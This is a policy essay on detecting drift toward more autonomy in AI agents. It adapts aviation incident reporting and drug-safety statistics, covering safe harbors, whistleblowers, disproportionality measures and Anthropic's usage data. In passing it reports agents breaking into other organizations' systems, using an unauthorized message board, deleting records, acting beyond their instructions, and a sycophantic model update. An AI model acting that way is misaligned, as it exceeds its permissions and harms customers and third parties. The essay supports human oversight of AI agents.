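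The new order nearly reverses the ASRS arrangement, in which NASA publishes a pilot's account but withholds the pilot's name from the FAA. Under the order, the FAA can know who sent the information but generally can't publish it, though it may release de-identified or combined findings. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator see that one agent had begun asking for approval less often, while the agent's customers might never find out.

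A closer match for AI is the FAA's rule on flight data. Airlines can run approved programs that routinely collect data from their flights, much as developers can collect traces. According to DOT, the federal transportation department, the FAA will not use this data to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) describes another program, for manufacturers that choose to disclose their own apparent violations. So aviation offers a precedent for protecting firms, but not for giving them both the confidentiality and the waiver of penalties that pilots can receive.

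### Drug reports name the product

Drug regulators keep people's identities confidential but disclose which product was involved. American companies identify patients to the FDA by a code instead of a name. The FDA may not reveal the identity of a doctor or patient who reports voluntarily, with narrow exceptions such as a malpractice suit between the two. The drug's name stays in the record and in the public database.

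Drug companies accept mandatory reporting partly because they don't have to accept blame when they report. Under the American regulation on adverse drug experiences, a company's report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company is free to deny that it did. This is fair because the company has to report adverse events whatever their cause. If every report counted as an admission, companies would have good reason to argue with doctors about causes before reporting anything.

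The rule protects a drug company much less than a waiver would. An injured patient can still sue, her lawyers can look for other evidence that the drug was responsible, and the FDA can still demand a new warning. The system works without a waiver because the FDA can act against a company that fails to report. A pilot needs a reason to volunteer something that only he may know, but a drug company has a legal duty to report, so the law only has to make honest reporting less frightening than concealment.

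Developers reporting drift should get the same treatment. A statement that approval requests fell by 30% between two releases should not count as an admission that the newer release is defective, because the older one may have requested approval too often. The Commission already takes this view of incident reports under the AI Act, and the public would lose almost nothing if it were extended to drift reports.

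### A safe harbor for developers

A waiver of sanction is harder to justify. The FAA can suspend a pilot's license, so it has a penalty to waive. Programmers have no such license, and the fines in the AI Act and California's SB 53 fall on companies, so an AI law that copied the ASRS waiver would mostly protect firms.

Supporters of these protections argue that firms know the most about incidents and have the most to lose by reporting them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the think tank IAPS's summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors for similar reasons. The benefit would come mainly from early warnings. When OpenAI staff noticed agents using an unauthorized message board in May 2026, nobody outside the company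 had yet suffered an intrusion. A report at that point could have done OpenAI little harm and helped Hugging Face, but a lawyer might well have advised against writing one.

That lawyer can now also cite events in Brussels. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their agents broke into other organizations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had asked, among other things, whether the breaches affected any organizations based in the EU.

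The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the companies pay large fines, the next developer whose agent escapes may disclose only what the law requires.

But the investigations are a poor argument for a broad waiver. Hugging Face had published its own account of the intrusion before OpenAI came forward, so regulators might have investigated even if OpenAI had said nothing. The Commission also appears to be concerned with how the companies contained and tested their models, not with their disclosure of the results. Even the FAA's terms, which exclude crimes and accidents, would probably not have covered the break-ins, though they would fit the warning signs in May much better.

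Critics of a safe harbor worry that firms would use it to escape responsibility, and aviation gives them some support. Just as an airline could hand its pilots blank report forms, a developer could have its legal department report every release as a precaution. A pilot also has a strong reason to fly carefully even when a fine is unlikely, because he is on the airplane. A developer, however, can gain from drift toward more autonomy, because fewer approval prompts make its product more pleasant to use and any damage falls on the customer.

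The FAA's conditions don't fit a large company well either. One manager may have chosen to reduce the prompts without the executives knowing, so a lawyer could argue either that the violation was deliberate or that it was inadvertent. The five-year rule would either disqualify a big developer almost permanently after its first violation or need so many exceptions that it became meaningless. If the law protected only unplanned changes, managers would also have a reason not to write down their plans.

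A ban on using reports as evidence could cause more problems for AI than it does in aviation. Little evidence derives from a pilot's account of one flight, but a developer might send a regulator a million traces. If the ban covered everything derived from them, the regulator could be unable to use most of the evidence about a product. The ban should cover the developer's written explanation but not the underlying traces.

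The FAA's waiver also differs from a liability safe harbor in whose rights it limits. The FAA gives up its own fines and suspensions, and the circular contains no promise of protection from lawsuits by people a pilot has harmed. A liability safe harbor could go further and take away a customer's right to compensation when an agent deletes her records. That would be a lot to give up for a report, especially since the customer would bear the loss.

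A limited waiver still seems worth trying for drift and near misses. The developer would have to report the problem promptly, before a customer or journalist exposed it, and repair it. The regulator would waive the fine for that first report but could publish a finding that named the product and release. Injured people could still sue, and the waiver would not cover break-ins or serious harm. This borrows the FAA's practice of making a finding without a penalty, and the published findings would give people studying drift the public record of small departures they need.

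SAFE, the industry's draft exchange, has no formal safe harbor. Its organizers are betting that cybersecurity firms' habit of sharing information about threats will be enough, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That may be because companies find it easy to support a draft that nobody has had to follow yet. SAFE couldn't create a full safe harbor on its own, because a private exchange can't waive a government fine, and a court may order it to hand over a report it promised to keep confidential.

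IAPS suggests another way to keep companies in a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith, which would make leaving expensive without excusing anyone's conduct. Where reporting is compulsory, IAPS also recommends penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Any waiver would need the same penalties, since a developer could otherwise claim the waiver with a report that left out the worst part.

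### Few developers to hide among

IAPS also proposes removing developers' names from potentially damaging reports to protect their reputations. Removing names protects pilots far better, because the United States has more than 800,000 of them. A reader would need about twenty yes-or-no facts, each ruling out half of the remaining candidates, to identify one pilot. If five companies make the leading coding agents, three such facts are enough to identify the developer. A report that mentions the week of a release, the approval menu and the type of customer may therefore identify the developer even without details of what the agent did.

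Deleting anything that might identify the people involved, as NASA does, would therefore remove much of the useful information. Aviation once made a similar concession. According to Eisenbraun, aviation groups agreed to support the ASRS only after airlines' names and aircraft makes and models were removed from its database. An analyst could still learn that crews misread a certain kind of chart, since the chart was the same whoever was flying, but would have found it very hard to identify a fault in one model of aircraft. NASA's public database now includes makes and models but still omits airlines' names.

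Drift is a change in a particular product, so removing the product's name can hide it. Suppose five coding agents handle equal numbers of tasks and each asks for approval 20 times per 100 tasks. One then drops to 5 while the others stay the same. The combined figure falls only from 20 to 17, which looks like a mild change across the industry instead of a large change in one agent. Calling the products A to E would keep the large change visible, but customers who knew the release dates could soon identify them.

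The custodian should therefore follow the drug regulators and publish the names of the product and release while protecting the people who reported. Developers could reasonably ask for a short delay when a report describes a security hole they haven't yet repaired, but not because a report is embarrassing. If a developer won't volunteer information on those terms, that is an argument for making reporting compulsory, as it is for drugs.

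### Employees who report

Naming the product in a report makes it harder to protect the developer's own staff. Suppose twelve engineers have access to the approval figures for the fifth release, and one of them tells an outside body that the figures have fallen sharply. The developer can check who opened the file that week, so removing her name from the report would do little to hide her identity. Customers are easier to protect because a complaint could have come from any of thousands of people.

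An AI engineer who reports an incident also has a different main fear from a pilot's, which is punishment by the employer rather than the regulator. The ASRS waiver limits only the FAA. Nothing in the circular stops an airline from disciplining a pilot, whose protection from the airline comes from confidentiality. Similarly, an AI regulator could waive all its fines and the engineer could still be fired.

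Whistleblower laws deal with that danger more directly. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The ASRS offers no such protection, but these laws are written for employees who have noticed something fairly serious. An engineer who reports that approval requests have fallen by a third may have seen neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach, and she would take a considerable risk by relying on a court to find otherwise.

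A law for AI reporting should therefore ban retaliation against anyone who reports honestly to the custodian, even if the concern proves minor or mistaken. It should also override confidentiality agreements for such reports. Employees would still be responsible for their own actions, so reporting shouldn't protect an engineer from being fired for secretly disabling a safeguard.

The custodian could also protect her by checking the report independently. If she says that the fifth release asks for approval less often than the fourth, the custodian's staff can run both releases on the same tasks and take the results to the developer. They need not mention her report, because the test results are evidence in themselves. To keep the timing from exposing her, the custodian should run such tests on every release, including those nobody has complained about.

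## Finding a trend in reports

If a custodian receives 200 reports of agents exceeding their instructions in one quarter and 600 in the next, it knows only that people sent more reports. Suppose 10,000 such events happened in each quarter, and users reported 2% of them in the first. Then a television program showed an agent deleting a family's photographs, and users reported 6% in the second. Reports tripled, although the number of events did not change.

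### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports depends on how much people use the agents, how often the agents overstep, and how often people report it:

reports = tasks × events per task × reporting fraction

The number of tasks is the denominator, the amount of use against which to count events. A custodian that sees only reports can't tell which of the three numbers has changed, as these invented quarters show:

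| What happened | Tasks | Events per 1,000 tasks | Reporting fraction | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 | 2% | 200 |
| Publicity | 10 million | 1 | 6% | 600 |
| More use | 30 million | 1 | 2% | 600 |
| Autonomy drift | 10 million | 3 | 2% | 600 |
| Drift that users have got used to | 10 million | 3 | 0.67% | 200 |

The last row is the most worrying. Agents overstep three times as often as at the start, but users have come to expect it and report it less often, so the number of reports stays flat.

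Report totals aren't used as rates in either of the older systems. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* says growth in the total number of reports probably comes from better reporting, and nobody can use the reports to estimate how often a reaction occurs. NASA received 90,100 aviation reports in 2014 and 107,879 in 2019. Neither that 20% rise nor the sharp fall during the pandemic shows that the risk of flying changed.

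Dividing the number of reports by the amount of use would correct for growth in use. Drug companies do this with sales figures, but *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* calls comparing the result with a known rate of illness "a crude exercise", because sales only approximate the number of patients and many reactions go unreported. The custodian of AI incident reports could measure use more accurately from developers' records. But it still couldn't tell whether a rise came from publicity or from drift in the AI's behavior, since either can raise the number of reports per task.

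### Comparing each product's share

Drug-safety analysts partly avoid the problem by looking at what share of a product's reports concern a particular event. If that share is larger than it is for other products, they call the difference disproportionality.

In this invented case, a custodian holds 10,500 reports about AI agents and codes some of them "acted beyond instructions". Call these overstepping reports.

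| | Overstepping reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | *a* = 40 | *b* = 460 | 500 |
| All other products | *c* = 300 | *d* = 9,700 | 10,000 |

Overstepping accounts for 8% of product A's reports and 3% of reports about all other products. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first percentage divided by the second, or about 2.67. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of percentages. Product A has 40 overstepping reports and 460 others, while the other products have 300 and 9,700, so the ROR is (40/460) ÷ (300/9,700), or about 2.81.

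The information component (IC) compares the observed count of reports with an expected count, *E*. Product A received 500 of the 10,500 reports, so if its reports resembled the whole database, it would have about 16.2 of the 340 overstepping reports. It has 40. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the observed count to *E*, after adding 0.5 to each. For Product A, it is 1.28. An IC of 0 means that the two counts are equal, and each additional point means that the ratio doubles.

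The added 0.5, which *Incretin-Based Drugs for Obesity* also uses, keeps tiny numbers from causing alarm. If an analyst expects 0.05 reports and receives one, that is 20 times the expected number. The IC would be 4.3 without the added 0.5, but is about 1.4 with it.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual thresholds:

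| Measure | Formula | Usual threshold | Product A |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 2.67 |
| ROR | *ad*/*bc* | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1, with at least 3 reports | 2.81 |
| IC | log₂[(*a* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5)], where *E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | 1.28 |

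Product A passes all three. Its chi-square, which measures how far the table departs from what chance would tend to produce, is about 36, and the confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 2.0 to 4.0. Analysts sometimes require five reports instead of three. That is sensible for a small database because, as *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* warns, a few extra reports can greatly inflate the odds ratio when the numbers are low.

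Passing the thresholds doesn't mean product A is more dangerous than its competitors. Suppose it handled 1 million tasks and the others handled 5 million combined. Users would then have sent 40 overstepping reports per million tasks about product A and 60 per million about the rest, so product A has the lower rate. Its odds ratio is high because its rate of other complaints is, proportionally, even further below its competitors' rate.

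For this reason, Cutroneo and colleagues distinguish a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is only the output of the calculation, from a signal in the full sense, which requires someone to check whether the problem is new and read the reports behind the number. For an AI agent, that person would also have to examine the traces and rerun the task on different releases.

### Drift shared by the whole market

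The odds ratio solves part of the publicity problem. If a news story makes product A's users three times as likely to report everything, product A's row becomes 120 and 1,380, and the odds ratio is still 2.81. The ratio also stays the same if users of every product become twice as likely to report overstepping, because *a* and *c* both double and the doubling cancels out.

Unfortunately, real drift across the whole market cancels out in the same way. Suppose every agent oversteps twice as often and the reporting fraction doesn't change. Product A now has 80 overstepping reports and the others have 600. The odds ratio is (80 × 9,700)/(460 × 600), which is still 2.81. The PRR falls slightly to 2.54 and the IC to 1.23, so product A looks slightly less unusual by those measures even though it oversteps twice as often.

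Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this. Twice as many events would change the table in the same way as people being twice as likely to report each one, so an analyst who corrects for a change in reporting would also remove any real change in the number of events.

A product can also lose its warning even if its behavior hasn't improved. If the other agents' overstepping reports double to 600 while product A's stay at 40, product A's PRR drops to 1.37, well below the threshold. Drug-safety researchers call a related problem masking, in which a large number of reports about one drug raises the expected count for the others and hides a true signal.

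Drift shared by similar products is a smaller problem for drug regulators because their databases cover thousands of unrelated medicines. A reaction common to every statin still stands out when compared with reports about antibiotics and painkillers. An AI database might cover five coding agents whose developers copy one another's features and compete to interrupt users less. All five could drift together, and reports about spreadsheets or video games would be a poor comparison because those products don't act on their own.

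Adding up the reports for all products would at least show that something had changed. In the example, overstepping rises from 3.2% to 6.3% of all reports. But publicity, such as a television program, could produce the same rise, so the custodian would need other evidence to tell whether the cause was drift.

### Comparing with earlier releases

An obvious fix is to compare each product with its own past. The fifth release goes in the top row of the table and an earlier release in the bottom row, so other products drifting in the same direction no longer affect the comparison.

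The choice of earlier release matters a great deal. In this example, each release of a product receives 500 reports:

| Release | Overstepping reports | PRR against the previous release | PRR against release 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | – |
| 2 | 24 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 29 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 35 | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 41 | 1.17 | 2.05 |

No comparison between consecutive releases reaches the threshold of 2, but the comparison of release 5 with release 1 does, with a chi-square of about 7. A custodian should therefore keep an early release as a fixed reference and compare every later release with it.

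*Metformin-associated diarrhea in FAERS* includes year-by-year results for a diabetes drug, which can show whether its ratio is stable. But comparing an AI product with its competitors each year would miss any drift they all share, because that drift cancels out within each year's comparison.

Comparisons with earlier releases have their own biases. For example, fixing other problems raises the share of reports that are about overstepping. Suppose release 1 drew 20 overstepping reports and 480 others, mostly about crashes. By release 5, the developer has fixed enough of the other problems to cut those reports to 230, but there are still 20 overstepping reports. The PRR for release 5 compared with release 1 is exactly 2 and the chi-square is about 4.5, which is enough to trigger a warning under the usual test.

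Customers may also have used the first release for practice projects but the fifth on live servers, where it has more opportunities to do something they didn't ask for. Similarly, doctors tend to give newer drugs to sicker patients, which makes the drugs look worse than they are. The custodian could compare only reports about similar tasks, but Cutroneo and colleagues warn that narrowing the comparison can also hide real problems. A cancer drug that damages the heart may not stand out among other cancer drugs, because many of them also damage the heart.

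### Publicity and newness

A New Zealand case shows how much publicity can change the number of reports. In 2017 the country switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports that reached the national monitoring center. Reports averaged 6 a month before any news coverage, 25.5 while newspapers covered the story, and about 79 in the months when television news ran it.

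The increase was uneven. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, while reports of irritability, which they didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 4.75. Comparing reports of overstepping with a complaint that should stay constant, such as billing errors, therefore wouldn't reliably correct for publicity either, because it works only if publicity raises all complaints equally. A television story about an agent that deleted photographs would probably prompt many more reports of deleted files than of billing errors.

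MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects experience more symptoms or blame the medicine for ones they would have had anyway. Publicity about an AI agent could likewise lead a user to blame it for a file she deleted herself. The publicity could also lead customers to turn their approval prompts back on, and then real overstepping would fall while reports of it rose.

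Attention to one product can also increase reports about similar products. After Bayer withdrew its statin cerivastatin over rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, reports of the condition increased for other statins too. In France, they more than doubled after warnings in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. An incident at one AI developer could similarly increase reports about others, which would look like drift across the industry.

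More recently, *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* found far more reports of hair loss with semaglutide and tirzepatide after 2022 than before. The FDA flagged hair loss as a possible side effect in 2023, and the researchers couldn't rule out media attention as the explanation. Growth in the number of people taking the drugs could also have contributed.

The number of reports also depends on how new a product is. For some drugs, reports peak in the first 18 months or so after approval and then decline, a pattern called the Weber effect. If reports about AI agents peak in the weeks after a release, the newest release will look worse than older ones. A custodian could reduce this bias by comparing reports from each release's first 30 days. Even then, people who install a release on its first day may be more adventurous than those who wait.

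Official attention may affect reporting more slowly. The European Union keeps a list of medicines under additional monitoring, partly to encourage reports about them. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) examined reports on 11 active substances for a year before and after they joined the list. They found no immediate jump for any of them, but a gradual increase afterwards. Drift would also produce a gradual increase, so if a custodian put an AI agent on a public watch list, the custodian might mistake the effect of the listing for drift.

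### Duplicates, version names and automated reports

The FDA's database contains duplicates because a patient and the manufacturer may each submit the same report. Suppose product A's 40 overstepping reports came from 20 events that a user and her employer had each reported. Without the duplicates, product A's PRR would fall from 2.67 to 1.39, and the product would fail all three tests.

Drug-safety researchers have no definitive way to find duplicates, and Cutroneo and colleagues expect some to remain after any cleaning. Duplicate AI reports are easier to find if the session left a trace, because two reports about the same session should have the same digital fingerprint. The custodian needs to match the reports before removing names and dates.

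One report may also name several products. A patient taking five medicines may have three reactions, and the FDA's format doesn't link specific medicines to specific reactions. Similarly, an AI agent may hand part of its task to another company's agent. If the report names both agents, the incident counts against both, even if only one overstepped.

An AI model can change while keeping the same name, which is mostly not a problem with tablets. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the model was still called GPT-4o. A table that sorted reports by that name would have put complaints from before and after the update in the same row. If 20 of 500 reports about an agent described overstepping before an unannounced update, and 40 of 500 did after it, the combined rate of 6% would hide the rise from 4% to 8%.

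Having too many version names is just as bad. If twelve reports of the same behavior were split evenly among six minor versions, each version would have only two, below the minimum of three. Reports should therefore include the exact build number, the model's identifier, and the versions of the agent's instructions and tools. The software should fill these in, because few users would know them. Analysts could then try several ways of grouping the versions, just as drug reviewers can look at bullous rashes alone or at all skin reactions.

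Software that writes reports automatically could distort the numbers most. If one customer's program read traces and filed 200 more overstepping reports about product A, the odds ratio would rise from 2.8 to 16.9. The behavior might be real, but the ratio would compare a product that has an automatic observer with products that don't. Competitors or pranksters could also send false reports in bulk. Opt-in surveys already have this problem, and many of them receive more responses from bots and AI agents than from real people, according to NORC's *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble*.

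A custodian should keep automated reports, since software may detect incidents that satisfied users ignore. It should label them, count them separately, and record when each customer's monitoring program started or changed. It should also record changes in its own collection methods, which can affect the totals. For example, the FDA plans to use its new Adverse Event Monitoring System for consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions as well as adverse event reports. Adding the complaints and submissions to the old drug totals would produce a sudden increase even if adverse events hadn't become more common.

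### Misuse in published research

Researchers often draw conclusions that disproportionality can't support. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo et al., 2024) cites research finding that more than 66% of published analyses over-interpreted their results. Some claimed that a drug caused the reaction, calculated how common the reaction was, or gave unjustified clinical advice. More than 75% left out information needed to repeat the analysis, such as the threshold or the comparison group.

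Public access contributed to the problem. Regulators put their databases online and others built easy search tools, so anybody could produce a ratio in minutes. But the public files of the FDA's main drug database omit the written accounts of individual cases, which reviewers need to judge whether a ratio means anything. If an AI custodian published its data this way, someone would soon use it to rank AI agents by disobedience. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of drugs directly, and the same objections apply to comparing AI products.

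Searching for many patterns at once also produces false alarms. Five agents with ten releases each and twenty event codes make 1,000 combinations. Even if nothing were wrong, the lower end of the confidence interval would exceed 1 by chance for about 25 of them, though requiring a minimum number of reports would remove some of these false alarms. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug studies, most of which had not dealt with this problem properly.

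Fusaroli and colleagues describe READUS-PV, a 14-item checklist that 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on. The items include the reason for the study, the comparison group, how researchers prepared the data, and whether anybody read the individual cases. The checklist covers how to report an analysis, not how to conduct one, and its creators left it to later studies to test whether it improves published work. An AI custodian could adopt it almost unchanged. The custodian should also choose its comparisons before looking at a new release, because an analyst who tries enough earlier releases will eventually find one that makes the new release look alarming.

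Even when analyzed well, reports suit some events better than others. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend spontaneous reports for rare events that are often caused by medicines, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms, and health-care databases for common illnesses such as heart disease. An agent creating a secret account for itself is like the rare heart rhythm, because it is striking and has few innocent explanations. An agent tidying forty extra files is more like a common illness. Much of autonomy drift probably consists of small, common actions like this, for which reports are the weaker source.

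### What the ASRS does with its reports

The FAA warns that ASRS data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Not everyone knows about the system, people differ in how serious they think an incident must be before they report it, and some file mainly to protect themselves from a penalty. Even so, people have often treated the database as statistically valid, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

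The public database has another bias. It includes fewer than 20% of submitted reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so analysts' priorities can create a trend. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, describes special projects in which analysts fully processed every report about drones or hazardous materials. If they had previously selected one in five reports on a subject, processing all of them would multiply its entries by five, even if incidents had not become more common.

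NASA does use the totals as a minimum. Pilots reported 34,404 cases of flying past an assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, so NASA could conclude that at least that many had happened, and probably many more. A minimum can be enough to show that a problem exists. If a developer states on its agent's label that the agent always asks before installing software, 500 verified reports of unapproved installations prove the label wrong, whatever fraction of cases gets reported. But a minimum of 500 one year and 800 the next doesn't establish a trend.

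NASA also tried to measure trends by surveying pilots. From 2001 to 2004, it and the research organization Battelle asked more than 29,000 pilots how much they had flown and how many incidents they had seen (General Aviation News, 2009). This was a sound idea because it reached pilots who would never have filed a report and also collected the denominator needed to calculate incident rates. But the questions were often badly worded, and a National Academies review found that respondents seemed to round their answers, since suspiciously many ended in 0 or 5. A survey of AI users would need a random sample drawn from developers' customer lists, and it would still miss anything the users hadn't noticed.

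Charles Billings, who helped found the ASRS, thought the value of incident reports came from reading them carefully, not from counting them. Hooey describes a case in which a pilot reported that his airplane's wings had oscillated after light turbulence. The airplane had aftermarket winglets (upturned wingtips). The ASRS passed the report to the FAA, which looked for similar incidents and found about forty. One programmer's complaint about forty reformatted files could likewise lead to the discovery of similar incidents, if the custodian had somewhere to look for them.

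## Measuring use directly

Drug regulators and airlines can check for similar incidents without waiting for more reports. The FDA can query health insurers' records, and airlines search their own flight recordings. This method, called active surveillance, uses routine records to measure events and use instead of relying on what people choose to report.

### What insurers' records showed about a blood thinner

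Dabigatran, a blood thinner sold as Pradaxa, reached American pharmacies in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. The FDA soon received many reports of serious and sometimes fatal bleeding. But all blood thinners cause bleeding, and few doctors still reported it for warfarin, which was more than fifty years old, so the reports couldn't show which drug caused more bleeding.

The FDA turned to Mini-Sentinel, the pilot for the current Sentinel system. Congress had told the agency in 2007 to build a system that could draw on the records of 100 million people by 2012. In Sentinel, insurers and health networks keep their own records of prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays, but arrange them in a common format. A coordinating center writes a question as a computer program and sends it to each of them. They run the program behind their own firewalls and generally send back only totals.

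Three FDA officials, Southworth, Reichman and Unger, compared bleeding rates on dabigatran and warfarin in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. New users with an irregular heartbeat had 1.6 stomach or intestinal bleeds per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin. The rates for bleeding inside the skull were 0.8 and 2.4. The large number of bleeding reports for dabigatran was probably due to the drug's newness.

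But these rates weren't adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 Medicare patients, who were older, did adjust for them. It also found less bleeding inside the skull on dabigatran, but 28% more major stomach and intestinal bleeding. Counting use corrects for uneven reporting, but it doesn't account for differences between the users of two products. A comparison of two coding agents would have the same weakness if cautious firms preferred one of them.

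### What flight recordings showed about a skipped check

In flight-data programs, airlines use software to check every flight's recording against limits chosen in advance, which might include a maximum descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute close to the ground. Analysts look for clusters of flights outside the limits at a particular airport or on a particular type of aircraft. At many airlines, only a designated gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can find out who was flying. Airlines can also contribute de-identified data to a national program in which MITRE, a nonprofit, combines the results so that each airline can compare its rates with the group's.

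Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, considers protection from enforcement critical to such sharing, according to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026).

Operators of business jets run similar programs, and one of their findings closely resembles autonomy drift. On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream jet ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, while trying to take off, and all seven people aboard died. The crew had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an airplane is parked, and had skipped the check that would have revealed it. The airplane's recorder showed that they had not completed that check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

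The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out how often crews failed to complete the check. The association pooled data from 143,756 flights by 379 business jets between 2013 and 2015. Crews had done only part of the check before 15.6% of the flights and none of it before another 2.0%.

A safeguard had fallen out of use, and pilots had little reason to report skipping it because nothing usually went wrong. The recordings showed this, but the industry counted how often it happened only after an accident. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* recommends using operational data to act before harm shows up in the traditional safety figures.

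### Anthropic's measurements

AI developers hold records that could serve the same purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sets. The first came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The researchers couldn't inspect the customer data themselves for privacy reasons, so they had Anthropic's model, Claude, classify it.

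A "turn" in the table is the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds, with little change over several months |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
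| Turns that users interrupted | 5% among users with about 10 sessions, about 9% among experienced users |
| Human interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025, 3.3 in December |
| Tool calls with apparent human involvement | 73% overall; 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

Experienced users approve more actions in advance but also interrupt more often. Anthropic takes this to mean that they switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It therefore advises against laws that would require a human to approve every action. The interpretation is plausible, but experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And if their turns last longer, they could interrupt more turns without interrupting more often per hour.

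The approval figures compare newcomers with veterans, not one release with the next. Suppose newcomers always use automatic approval in 20% of sessions and veterans in 40%. If veterans grow from a quarter of all sessions to three-quarters, the overall share rises from 25% to 35%, even though the product and each group's habits have stayed the same. An influx of newcomers could also hide a real rise. To detect drift, the custodian should compare users with similar experience on each release. Even this comparison could be biased, because people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

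Anthropic can't reliably link tool calls into sessions, so the 73% isn't a rate per task. An agent that makes 200 calls to finish one job counts 200 times as heavily as an agent that makes only one call. Claude also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound.

### Capability, permission and unrequested action

A record of AI use can mix up three quantities that need separate measurements:

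| Quantity | Where to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Tests on set tasks | It can build a billing program without help |
| What users allow it to do | Settings, permissions and approvals | A programmer turns on automatic approval |
| What it does unasked | Traces, compared with the request and the label | It logs in to a customer database to see how dates are stored |

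METR measures the first with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

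The 27 hours measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the agent runs unsupervised, so that growth is not in itself drift. A coding agent could go from one-hour to 27-hour tasks while still asking before every command. Even an agent with no new ability could drift if its developer gradually stopped showing approval prompts.

Anthropic's figures show how far use can lag behind capability. METR had estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. As Anthropic warns, these numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first measures human working time and the second measures the agent's running time. The trends are better evidence. The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, then shortened somewhat after mid-January, though the models had presumably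 not become less capable. Anthropic suggests that new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work may explain the decline.

Coding ability is also weak evidence of an agent's judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent might likewise finish a day's programming correctly but misjudge whether its user wanted the work done.

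The third quantity matters most for drift, but Anthropic's study comes close to measuring it in only two places. Claude scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for autonomy, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for acting independently, but the company treats these scores as rough comparisons. The study also found that 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive", a category that combines doing too much with being slow or stuck.

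### Counting what an agent does unasked

A direct count could catch the worst case for a reporting system, in which agents overstep three times as often but users have stopped bothering to report it. Researchers could draw a random sample of 10,000 tasks from each of two releases. If the true rate of overstepping rises from 1 to 3 per 1,000 tasks, the samples should contain about 10 and 30 cases, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

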